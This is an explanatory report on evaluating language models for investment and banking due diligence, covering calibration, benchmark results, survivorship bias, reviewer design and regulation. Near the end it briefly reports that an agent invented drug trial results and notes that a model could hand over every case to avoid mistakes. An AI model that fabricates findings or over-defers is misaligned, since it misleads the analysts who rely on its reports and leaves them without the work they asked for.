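Analyst A's score is (0.05² + 0.10² + 0.20² + 0.40²) ÷ 4 = 0.053. Analyst C was perfect on two borrowers, but two confident mistakes make the overall score much worse. The score also encourages honesty. An analyst who believes the chance is 10% expects a score of 0.09 from saying so, 0.10 from saying 0%, and 0.13 from saying 30%.

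Probabilities also make it possible to test calibration. An analyst is well calibrated if events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. A single default can't refute a 10% estimate. But if an analyst gives each of 200 independent loans a 10% chance of default, about 20 should default, and the number will usually fall between 12 and 28 by chance. If 35 default, the analyst was too optimistic.

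Good calibration isn't enough, because an analyst who knows that 10% of borrowers default can be well calibrated by predicting 10% for every borrower without opening a file. A better analyst might correctly divide the borrowers into a half with a 2% risk and a half with an 18% risk. This would be worth a lot to a bank, but it improves the expected Brier score only from 0.090 to 0.084, and it takes about 410 loans to show that the difference isn't luck.

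Good forecasters' scores are also close together in practice. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives scores of 0.101 for GPT-4.5 and 0.081 for superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests) as of October 2025. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting agents, estimates that distinguishing a strong model from the market's consensus would take between 2,200 and 15,500 predictions.

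### A venture fund's record

The study closest to real diligence comes from a British early-stage fund manager. Tang and Carson (2026), in *DealsFlow*, describe a system in which GPT-6 Luna reads a start-up's pitch deck and web evidence and rates the company in six categories. Code limits any high factual rating that no outside source corroborates. The model then makes a second, skeptical pass that can only lower the ratings. They ran the system on 243 investments the fund had made since 2015 and compared the scores with each investment's value in July 2026, as a multiple of its cost.

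Differences in the investments' ages distort even this simple comparison. The fund had not written off any of the 73 investments from the last two years, since young companies have had little time to fail. As a result, the year of investment alone separated write-offs from the rest with an AUC of 0.72. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor ranks above a randomly chosen write-off, so guessing gives 0.5. Tang and Carson therefore based their main results on the 142 investments that were at least three years old, of which 43 were write-offs.

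| What ranks the companies | Rank correlation with the multiple | 95% interval | AUC for write-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of factual categories with outside evidence | 0.22 | 0.05 to 0.37 | 0.61 |
| Regression on sector, stage and first check | 0.27 | 0.11 to 0.43 | 0.64 |
| The model's ratings alone | 0.38 | 0.24 to 0.51 | 0.68 |
| The full system | 0.45 | 0.32 to 0.57 | 0.71 |

A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the scores put the companies in exactly the order of their multiples, and 0 would mean no relation. A reader can check the first interval with a standard formula, which converts the correlation r to ½ ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)) and gives the result a standard error of 1 ÷ √(n − 3):

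0.224 ± 1.96 ÷ √139 = 0.224 ± 0.166

Converting this back gives an interval of 0.06 to 0.37, almost the same as the one Tang and Carson got by resampling the deals. The number of corroborated categories therefore has some relation to success, but as a predictor it could be almost useless or nearly as good as the model.

The full system clearly beat that baseline on rank correlation. Its advantage over the regression, which needs no language model, is less certain because the intervals overlap and Tang and Carson didn't test the difference directly.

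Hindsight could also explain part of the 0.45. The web searches had no date limit, the company register showed each company's current status, and the model's knowledge cutoff was May 2026. Companies that later more than doubled in value had outside evidence for 64% of their factual categories, compared with 38% for write-offs. Tang and Carson say they can't tell whether promising start-ups had more evidence from the beginning or success brought press coverage that the search found years later.

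The outcomes are partly judgments too. Many of the multiples are based on the fund manager's valuations of companies it still holds, and 26 of the 142 were still valued at cost. Returns are also very uneven. Ten companies account for half of the portfolio's value, so a system could rank most companies well and still miss those ten.

### The deals that nobody made

All 243 companies had already passed the fund's own review. Nobody recorded what happened to the applicants the fund rejected, so the study can't show how many good companies the system would have turned away. This gap matters because the fund can set DealsFlow to reject applications below a threshold automatically, while only a person can approve one.

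Missing outcomes also make it hard to compare a model with the people it might replace. Suppose a fund invests in 50 of 1,000 applicants, and a model would also have picked 50, but only 15 of the same ones. The fund knows the outcomes for those 15 but not for the model's other 35 picks. If 5 of the 15 succeeded, the model's success rate could be anything from 10% to 80%.

The investment can also change the outcome. In the DealsFlow data, the fund's biggest current successes had received an average of 3.2 rounds of funding from it, compared with 1.4 for companies still valued at cost. The fund probably kept investing in companies that were doing well, but its money may also have helped them succeed. A rejected applicant that later shut down might have survived with the same support.

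A fund can cheaply recover part of the missing record by checking company registers to see which rejected applicants still exist, and news reports to see which raised money or found a buyer. A lender could go further and approve a small random sample of borderline applications. This would cost money, but it would give the lender outcomes for applicants that neither its staff nor the model selected.

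### Start-up founders in VCBench

*VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) avoids relying on one fund's choices by collecting the profiles of 9,000 start-up founders. The model is given each founder's education, career and industry, with names removed, and predicts whether the founder succeeded. Success means that the company raised more than $500 million, or was worth more than that when it was sold or listed its shares. By this definition, 810 of the founders succeeded.

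GPT-4o had the best combined score of the nine models. It picked out 16.2% of the successful founders, and 29.1% of its picks were right. DeepSeek-V3's picks were right more often, 59.1% on average, but it found only 24 of the 810 successful founders. Chen, Ternasky and colleagues conclude that several models outperform leading venture capital firms, whose real-world picks succeed 5.6% of the time. Their comparison depends on an adjustment, because 9% of founders in the test succeed, compared with 1.9% in reality.

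The adjustment can be done from the published figures. GPT-4o picked 16.2% of the successes and about 3.9% of the failures. At the real success rate, the share of its picks that succeed would be:

(0.019 × 0.162) ÷ (0.019 × 0.162 + 0.981 × 0.039) = 7.4%

This is still better than the top firms' 5.6%, so the higher success rate in the test doesn't explain the model's lead, but the selection of founders in the test may. VCBench counts a company as a failure if it raised little at the start and had no sale, listing or substantial later funding within eight years. This seems to leave out companies in between, such as one that sold for $100 million. Real investors have to distinguish future giants from those companies too, and can invest only if the founder accepts their money.

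The models may also have benefited from hindsight. With web search, a model could identify 15% of the successful founders from their anonymized profiles, compared with 1.3% without it. Even when names are removed, a model can draw on training data about which industries produced giant companies in the 2010s, when most of these start-ups began. Testing models on new founders would avoid this problem, but results for founders who start in 2026 would not be available until 2034.

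### Trading returns

Share prices give faster results. *StockBench* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) had 13 models trade 20 large US stocks for 82 days in 2025, after the models' knowledge cutoffs. The models' returns, averaged over three runs, ranged from −2.8% to 2.5%, compared with 0.4% for buying all 20 stocks equally and holding them. Eight of the 13 models beat that baseline, although the paper's summary describes most as struggling to do so.

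Neither description says much about skill. If a portfolio's return typically differs from the baseline's by 8 percentage points over a year, luck alone would produce a typical difference over 82 trading days of:

8 × √(82 ÷ 252) = 4.6 points

The best model led by 2.1 points. Rankings also changed with the market. In a separate comparison, GPT-OSS-120B came last while prices were falling and first while they were rising. StockBench leaves out trading costs, although *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* (Nguyen and Pham, 2026) lists it among the few studies that include them.

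*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* uses a stronger test. It separates returns due to stock selection from returns due to exposure to the market and to styles such as growth stocks, using 91 runs of six models over a crash, a slow decline and a rise. This exposure accounted for 78% of the return in the median run, and no run showed a significant gain from stock selection. Compared with random stocks from the same industry on the same day, the average decision ranked at the 54th percentile, where 50 means no skill. Two runs of the same model with different random seeds ended 5.2 points apart on average, so a benchmark that runs each model once could easily rank the models wrongly.

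Published trading results are often much more impressive. *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs* (Zhang, 2026) audited 91 papers on the subject, 75 of which contained a trading test. Half of those tests deducted no trading costs, the median test lasted 12 months, and only 9% of the papers corrected for the number of strategies tried. That correction matters a great deal over one year, because the best of 20 independent strategies with no skill will show a Sharpe ratio of about 1.9 on average. The median ratio in the 13 papers that gave one in their abstract or conclusion was 2.0.

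Small changes to a test can reverse the result. Nguyen and Pham describe a system with a reported 23% return on Microsoft shares. When other researchers tested it over a slightly different period and included trading costs, it lost 22%.

Another problem with using share returns to test diligence is that a share's price already reflects what other investors expect. A model can analyze a company correctly and earn nothing because everyone else reached the same conclusion. A buyer of a private company mostly needs to know whether the accounts, contracts and forecasts are sound, and returns on large listed stocks are a poor measure of that.

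### Companies missing from the test

Survivorship bias arises when a test leaves out companies that failed. Suppose 20 of 100 borrowers fail, and a database has since dropped 15 of the failures. A model that approves every loan is right 80% of the time, but on that database it will score 80 out of 85, or 94%. The trading study shows the effect with real data. Its 56 stocks are today's large companies. Held in equal amounts, they returned 40.1% in 2020, while a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index returned 17.2%. An agent trading those 56 stocks could therefore have beaten the index without any skill.

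Kong, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* that survivorship bias can enter even when nobody picks stocks. Question writers who draw on news coverage ask mostly about companies still in the news and rarely about those that quietly failed. Training text also contains more about large, lasting companies, which may lead a model to prefer them.

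Survivorship is one of five recurring biases in the review. The others are look-ahead bias, narrative bias (a coherent story that the evidence doesn't support), objective bias (training that rewards confidence over admitting doubt) and cost bias (ignoring the expense of trading and of running the model). Kong and colleagues searched 164 conference papers from 2023 to 2025 for discussion of these biases. They found that 26.8% of the papers discussed look-ahead bias and 1.2% (two papers) discussed survivorship bias. No more than 28% discussed any one of the five.

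Xia and colleagues found that 48 of 80 trading studies reported controls for survivorship, which seems to conflict with the two papers, but they counted only systems that place trades, where the problem is well known, and included studies up to September 2026. Kong and colleagues covered language models in finance generally, including work on summaries and document extraction. Diligence benchmarks are closer to that wider group, so their users should check for themselves whether failures are missing.

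### Forecasting contests

Forecasting contests provide many outcomes quickly, and their participants forecast before anyone knows the answers. Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting systems. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, down from 20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026.

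The summer result had a p-value of 0.935, which implies a margin of error of about six points. Either side could therefore be ahead by about that much, so the result doesn't prove that the two are equally good. Human professionals took the top four places in the individual ranking and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring.

A second comparison supports the same conclusion but has a weaker human baseline. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* bases its claim on a benchmark that includes superforecasters' forecasts. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters made those forecasts in July 2024 and worked largely alone. Metaculus avoids relying on old forecasts by having its professionals answer the same new questions as the bots.

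Some contest questions resemble parts of due diligence. In spring 2026, Metaculus asked how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to list its shares by mid-March. A model that answers such questions well can weigh public evidence and give sensible probabilities. Those skills would help it estimate whether Calder's water utility will cancel its contract within a year.

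Diligence also requires someone to read confidential contracts, find the cancellation clause, and recognize that it raises a question worth forecasting. In a forecasting contest, the organizers supply the question and settle it within months, whereas it may take years to learn whether a purchase was good or bad.

Some forecasters are also shown a market price, which a buyer of a private company like Calder doesn't have. According to *The copier line*, a critique of ForecastBench, 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than the market price they had been shown, and none demonstrably beat it. Some direct evidence also suggests that skill doesn't transfer easily. In *LiveTradeBench* (2025), models that traded stocks well did not necessarily do well in prediction markets, where people bet on events, though 50 days of trading is a short test.

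A deal team can use the contests' method on its own questions. Before a purchase, both the model and the analysts could estimate the chances that the largest customer will renew, that revenue will reach 90% of the forecast, and that the company will break a loan condition. Ten such questions per deal give faster results than waiting for a sale. They aren't ten independent tests, since a bad year affects many of them together. If forecasting success on any two questions about a deal has a correlation of 0.3, the ten are worth:

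10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.3) = 2.7 independent questions

That still cuts the number of deals needed to match 780 independent decisions to about 290.

### Outcomes or process

Some researchers treat outcomes as the only final test of a judgment. A rubric records what experts believe, and experts can share a mistake. A model can also learn to satisfy a rubric without making better investments. StockBench's results partly support this concern, because models that did well on financial questions did not reliably trade well.

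The opposite view is that evaluators have to judge the process, because outcomes depend too much on luck and come too late. A buyer choosing a system this year can't wait for 780 decisions. Grading by results also builds outcome bias into the test.

DealsFlow shows that checking a system's process gives an answer much sooner than waiting for outcomes. Tang and Carson studied 20 new applications, whose outcomes nobody knows yet, as well as past investments. Two reviewers checked 240 claims in the system's reports on the new applications against the cited sources and found 84% fully supported, with a margin of error of at least five points. They also found nine important issues the reports missed, and 14 of the 20 reports needed a correction. Analysts took 18.9 minutes per application with the system and 44.7 without it. The reviewers worked with the fund manager, so an outside check would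 be more convincing, but the fund can already use these results to decide what to fix. Even after at least three years each, the 142 past investments show only that the scores are related to success, and it is uncertain how strongly or why.

The disagreement depends on whether a better process leads to better outcomes, which can be tested. An evaluator could grade memos from past deals without knowing the results, then check whether the deals with higher grades did better. If the true correlation were 0.2, detecting it would take about 190 deals, more than most funds make in a decade, so several funds would have to pool their records. Until somebody does this, process is the better basis for grading an individual memo. Outcomes are more useful across many memos, where they can show that a model's probabilities are too optimistic or that a rubric rewards the wrong things.

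## Deciding how far to rely on a model

A firm that has to choose a system quickly usually starts with published scores. It then has to use those scores to decide what the model may do, such as look up figures, draft a memo, or clear a contract that no person will read.

### The best model depends on the test

Finance Agent tests models on research questions about filings, GAUGE has agents build valuations, and DeepFinance gives agents a data room. The table ranks five model families on each. Version numbers come first because the tests used different releases of the models.

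| Model family | Finance Agent 2.1 (November) | GAUGE (July) | DeepFinance (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable | 5.2: 1st, 69.5% | 5: 1st, 53.4 points | 5.1: 6th, 45.6% |
| Claude Opus | 5.5: 3rd, 67.9% | 4.8: 2nd, 49.6 points | 5.5: 2nd, 54.8% |
| GPT Sol | 6.1: 21st, 61.8% | 5.6: 3rd, 46.5 points | 6.1: 4th, 54.3% |
| GPT Astra | 6: 31st, 60.4% | Not tested | 6: 1st, 57.6% |
| Gemini | 4 Argon: 4th, 67.7% | 3.1 Pro: 14th, 36.8 points | 4 Argon: 8th, 41.4% |

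GPT-6 Astra leads DeepFinance, but on Finance Agent it ranks behind four models that cost less than ten cents per question, while Astra costs $7.82. Claude Fable leads two of the tests and ranks sixth on the third, where Hahn and colleagues call it "not worth the cost".

Different model versions could explain Fable's results, but not Astra's. Thirteen models appear under the same name on both Finance Agent and DeepFinance, and the rank correlation between their scores on the two tests is only 0.27. Leaving out Astra raises it to 0.55, so the tests agree somewhat about the other twelve. The software used to run the models also differed between the tests. Hahn and colleagues ran each model in the program where people are most likely to use it, such as Claude Code for Claude and Codex for GPT.

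The choice of benchmark matters most for a firm that wants to save money. Inkling 2 Small and Claude Sonnet 5.5 score within 0.3 points of each other on Finance Agent, but Inkling costs $0.18 per question and Sonnet costs $6.95. On DeepFinance, Sonnet meets 54.6% of the criteria and Inkling meets 29.8%. Inkling looks like a bargain for questions about filings, but a firm that chose it for deal work because of its Finance Agent score would probably regret it.

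The top model can also change within a single test, depending on the task or the judge. On the previous version of Finance Agent, Vals AI ranked Gemini 4 Argon first in five of the nine categories, including earnings analysis, but Muse Spark 1.2 led in financial modeling. In the longer conversations of *Bank-World*, Claude Opus had the highest average score when GPT Sol judged, but Gemini led by 0.005 when Opus judged. Newer versions are not always better. GPT-6.2 Sol scores three points lower on Finance Agent than GPT-6.1 Sol.

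The product a firm buys may also differ from what anyone has tested. OpenAI sells GPT-6 Astra to investment bankers in a product that connects it to data from firms such as PitchBook (Lucy, 2026, *OpenAI launches financial tool for Wall Street bankers*). Those connections could improve its answers about companies, as access to a database did for Claude on FinRetrieval, but neither ranking measures this.

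### Partial credit and finished work

In Handshake AI's simulated bank, the leading models scored around 70% with partial credit, while Claude Opus 5 completed only about 11% of the tasks to a passable standard. Someone might delegate the work on the basis of the first figure, but not the second.

The gap appears in many tests. Lau and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 met just over half of the criteria on BankerToolBench, but met every critical one on only 2% of tasks. On the previous version of Finance Agent, the leading model in August scored 60.6% with partial credit and 50.9% when an answer had to pass every check, according to AllMind's *AI Financial Research Benchmarks* (2026). The gap is smaller there because most questions are narrower than a banker's assignment.

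A single model's results can differ widely between benchmarks. GLM 5.3 scores 65.0% on Finance Agent and 27.5% on DeepFinance. On the 80 finance tasks in *DAYJOB* (2026), where an attempt must meet every criterion to pass, its pass rate is 6.0%.

Partial credit can also hide differences between systems. In *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of financial spreadsheets, models' scores are much closer together than their pass rates because even failed attempts meet the many criteria for structure and format. In *FinFIRST* (2026), a test of financial search, finding raw information earns 60% of the points and checking the source earns 17%. A model could therefore score well on the test while often failing to verify what it found.

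A model's average score and the number of tasks it fully completes can move in opposite directions. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026), a test outside finance, had agents continue work that another agent had started. When a Kimi model received better-organized notes, its average score fell by 3.3 points, but it fully completed 67 more tasks.

A strict pass rate can understate how often a model makes the right main decision. *RiskReason* (2026), for example, fails a response if any required part is wrong, even if the main decision is right. A looser standard can pass a response that contains a serious mistake. In one *DAYJOB* task, an agent can find a $25.7 million overstatement, place a hold because of it, wrongly lift the hold, and still pass at a 95% threshold because it failed only one criterion. A firm should therefore decide which mistakes would be unacceptable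 and count those separately.

Which measure matters depends on who will handle the output. If nobody will check it, the strict rate is the relevant one. If an analyst will correct it, the question is whether the draft saves time. On BankerToolBench's five-hour tasks, 16% of GPT-5.4's outputs needed only light edits. Suppose an analyst needs one hour to check a draft and make light edits, and has to start again if the draft is worse than that. The average saving is:

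0.16 × 4 hours − 0.84 × 1 hour = −0.2 hours

The analyst would lose 12 minutes per task. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because a weak draft can still be useful. More than half of the bankers said they would use the output as a starting point, according to The Decoder's *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready*. If each weak draft saved half an hour overall instead of wasting an hour, the analyst would save about an hour per task on average. A firm can find out which case applies by timing its own analysts.

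### What a reviewer adds

Most firms would have a person check the model's work. Suppose a data room contains 12 material issues, and the model finds each one with a probability of 90%, independently of the others. The chance that it finds all 12 is:

0.90¹² = 28%

If a model has a 90% chance of finding each issue, a reviewer who catches 70% of what it misses raises that chance to 97%. But some issues are hard for both to find, such as a consent letter missing from the file. If the reviewer therefore catches only 30% of what the model misses, the combined chance is 93%.

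| Review | Each issue found | All 12 found | Average number missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 28% | 1.2 |
| Catches 70% of the model's misses | 97% | 69% | 0.36 |
| Catches 30% of the model's misses | 93% | 42% | 0.84 |

The reviewer would have to catch about 91% of the model's misses for a 90% chance of finding all 12. The reviewer's general skill therefore matters less than how often they catch what the model misses. A firm can measure this by planting issues the model is known to miss and counting how many the reviewer finds.

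Consulting a second model may add little, because models often miss the same things. A team that compared the answers of three frontier models in DeepFinance would still have missed the saving from moving the closing date, because none of them found it.

A reviewer who reads only the model's memo can check the issues it mentions but is unlikely to notice any it missed. One who reads the main contracts and lists the issues before reading the memo is less likely to make the same mistakes as the model. This takes longer, so a firm might reserve it for documents where a missed issue would change the price or stop the deal.

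### Professionals who trusted the model too much

The 70% and 30% in the example are assumptions. Experiments show that access to a model can make a professional's own judgment worse. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues randomly assigned 758 BCG consultants to work with or without GPT-4. On product development tasks that suited the model, those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of them, worked 25.1% faster and produced better work.

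The researchers designed another task so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. The consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with managers. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer. Of the consultants who worked without GPT-4, 84.5% chose the right brand, compared with 70% of those who had it and 60% of those who had it along with a short training on how to use it.

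The experiment is closer to diligence than most, because finding the right answer required comparing the interviews with the figures. Graders rated the GPT-4 users' written recommendations more highly, even though more of those recommendations were wrong. A senior colleague who judged the memos by their writing would have trusted the wrong ones. Today's models would probably solve that task, so the 14- to 25-point loss doesn't predict what would happen now. DeepFinance suggests that current models still fail to reconcile conflicting sources, so the same kind of error remains possible on harder files.

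Time savings alone are weak evidence that supervision works. DealsFlow more than halved the time analysts spent on each application, but most of its reports needed a correction. A firm that measures only the time saved could reward analysts for checking less.

### A test of money-laundering investigations

Banks also investigate customers and payments for signs of money laundering. An analyst reviews an alert and decides whether to close it or escalate it to a more senior investigator. Randall (2026), in *Can AI spot AML red flags?*, reports on L1 AML Bench, which Bretton AI released in December 2026. The benchmark gave 14 models 79 investigations. A model passed only if it closed or escalated the alert correctly and wrote an accurate record that the bank could defend.

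| Model | Investigations passed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 43% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 40% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 34% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33% |

With 79 cases, each figure has a margin of error of about 11 points, so the order is uncertain. The order also differs from DeepFinance's, in which Astra came first and Argon eighth.

The models matched the human analysts' decision in 65% of attempts, but only 28% also met the standard for the record. More than half of the matching decisions therefore had inadequate reasoning or documentation. How good 65% is depends on how many cases needed escalation. If 60% did, a model that escalated everything would match the analysts nearly as often.

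Most incorrect decisions came from poor judgment of the facts rather than wrong facts, and judgment errors made up at least 70% of incorrect decisions for 11 of the 14 models. Eight models missed necessary escalations, the more dangerous mistake for a bank, more often than they raised false alarms. On cases with ten or more counterparties, the average pass rate was 13%.

Randall concludes that AI "catches less than half", but that figure is a pass rate, not a detection rate. A model that correctly escalated a suspicious payment but wrote a poor record would fail the test. The human analysts' decisions also serve as the answer key, so a model fails if it disagrees with one, even if another analyst would question that decision. Randall notes that Bretton AI sells banks AI services for this kind of work.

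All 14 models failed the same 24 of the 79 cases. If each model had a 28% chance of passing any case, independently of the others, all 14 would fail together in about 1% of cases (0.72¹⁴), or fewer than one of the 79. Some cases are clearly hard for every model or have a faulty answer key. Having a second model check the first would seldom help with these cases, so the bank would need people to look at them.

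### What supervisors expect

For 15 years, US banks followed guidance known as SR 11-7 on how to test and control their models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, replaced it on April 17, 2026. The Federal Reserve expects the new guidance to matter most for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC's bulletin on the guidance, *Model Risk Management* (2026), describes the new approach as risk-based. The agencies also withdrew a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering and the OCC's 1997 guidance on credit scoring, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

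The new guidance on model risk excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", according to American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026). It therefore covers a bank's statistical model of loan defaults but not a language model that writes the memo recommending the loan.

The OCC (2026) has since given its examiners a framework for reviewing how banks use what it calls "Super Intelligence", including in credit decisions. It includes a defined purpose, permitted use and risk tier for each system, as well as human control, testing, monitoring and checks on vendors. It distinguishes a human in the loop, which usually means a person approves each decision, from a human on the loop, where a person monitors the system and can step in. The framework dates from early November 2026 and is a resource for examiners that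 adds no new expectations for banks, according to Newsroom America.

Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and that their umbrella group has published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use. A bank that uses a language model to assess borrowers should therefore expect an examiner to ask how it tested the model, even though the main guidance on models doesn't apply.

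Company analysis as such, including valuing Calder Pumps or reading its contracts, isn't on the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses as adopted in 2024. The list does cover systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness, except to detect fraud, and systems that assess risk and set prices for people's life and health insurance. A lender could therefore come within the rules if the system it used to analyse Calder also rated the credit of a founder who personally guarantees the loan. So could a buyer whose system recommended which of Calder's employees to dismiss, because the list also covers some decisions about workers.

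Regulators are starting to use the Digital Operational Resilience Act, the EU's law on technology risks at financial firms, to require firms to know their full chain of suppliers, according to the CFA Institute's *AI Hype Meets Gatekeepers* (2026). Two AI products may depend on the same underlying provider, so a firm that buys both may not have an independent check or a backup.

Guidance for banks doesn't bind most private equity funds, but professional standards can still apply to their staff. The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, requires a reasonable basis for any recommendation. An analyst could traditionally show that basis by reproducing the analysis, but a language model may answer the same prompt differently the second time. The institute describes a summit where speakers recommended disclosing which steps people did, which the AI did, and how someone validated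 the results. They also stressed that a firm remains liable for work it delegates to AI.

### A test of the firm's own

No published benchmark uses a firm's own documents, standards and analysts, so the firm should also run its own test. It can start with past deals that closed some months after the model's measured cutoff, and limit any search tool to documents from before the as-of date. The test should also include deals the firm turned down, since a model that approves everything would otherwise look good. The firm may have had to destroy its documents from the rejected deals, and its confidentiality agreements may forbid sharing the remaining documents with an AI company, so a lawyer should check before anyone uploads a file.

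The answer key should come from what the firm wrote at the time, such as the diligence memo, the lawyers' list of issues and the valuation that went to the committee. But these papers contain the firm's oversights, so a model shouldn't automatically lose marks for finding something new. Two experts who didn't work on the deal can judge such findings from the original documents.

The same two experts should mark the model's work independently. If they still disagree on a point after comparing reasons, both answers should count as acceptable. For at least a few deals, an analyst who didn't work on them should do the same task, and the experts should mark both memos without knowing which is the model's. Otherwise, the firm will be comparing the model with a perfect analyst instead of the one it would actually use.

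Results for different kinds of work should stay separate. *Investor's Last Exam* (2026) does this for 86 investment tasks, with separate results for calculation, evidence, consistency of decisions and uncertainty, among others. Suppose a firm tests a model on 12 deals, each with 40 items that the documents settle and 10 that require judgment:

| Kind of item | Number | Acceptable answers | Share |
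|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable | 480 | 466 | 97% |
| Judgment | 120 | 84 | 70% |
| All | 600 | 550 | 92% |

The overall 92% mostly reflects how many checkable items the firm included. If each deal had 20 items of each kind, the same model would score about 84%. Even at 97%, the model got 14 answers wrong, or more than one per deal.

The 70% is also imprecise. If judgments about the same deal have a correlation of 0.2, the 120 items carry as much information as 43 independent ones, so the margin of error is about 14 points. The firm can't yet tell whether the model's judgment is acceptable 60% of the time or 80%, so it should add deals as they close.

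### When the model should hand over

The firm also needs a rule for when the model must abstain, meaning that it leaves a question to a person. Suppose an analyst can answer a question for $500, and an undetected mistake costs $10,000 on average. The model should hand over the question whenever its chance of being wrong is above:

$500 ÷ $10,000 = 5%

The test can reward this behavior by giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for handing over and −19 for a wrong answer. At a 95% chance of being right, answering is then worth exactly as much as handing over:

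0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 19 = 0

Many benchmarks encourage models to guess. Under the strict scoring in *Investor's Last Exam*, a task with no submission gets zero, so a model has nothing to lose by guessing. Incentives like this may be part of why an agent in BankerToolBench invented trial results for ASLAN's drug.

The rule works only if the model's stated confidence is accurate, so the firm has to check that confidence on the questions the model chose to answer. If the model answers 60 independent questions without a mistake, the firm can be about 95% sure that the true error rate is below 5%. On judgment questions, which may have no single right answer, an answer should count as a mistake only if neither expert would defend it.

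A model should hand some cases to a person however confident it is, such as when a document is missing, two sources give different figures for the same item, or an instruction conflicts with the firm's policy. The firm should include such cases in the test. It should also count unnecessary handovers, because a model can avoid mistakes by handing over every case, but then it saves no work.

### From results to permissions

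The firm should set the pass mark before it sees any results, or it may settle for whatever the model achieves. The CFA Institute's checklist asks how long a firm runs an AI-assisted process alongside its existing one, and what would make it pass or fail. For the model in the example, the permissions during that period might be:

| Work | What the model may do | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
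| Copying figures from the accounts | Complete it, with a source for each figure | Checks a sample, and every figure that affects the price |
| Finding material issues | Make a list | Makes a separate list of the main issues before reading the model's |
| Choosing growth and discount rates | Propose a range, with reasons | Chooses the values and explains them |
| Recommending the deal | Argue for and against it | Decides |

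These permissions should apply to one version of the model with one set of tools. GPT-6.2 Sol scored three points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol on Finance Agent, which shows why the firm should repeat its test before accepting an update. James Hadfield, a risk executive, warned at the CFA Institute's summit that approved tools tend to spread into uses nobody approved. A model that passed a test on copying figures might be setting growth rates a year later, so someone at the firm should regularly compare what the model is used for with what the firm tested.
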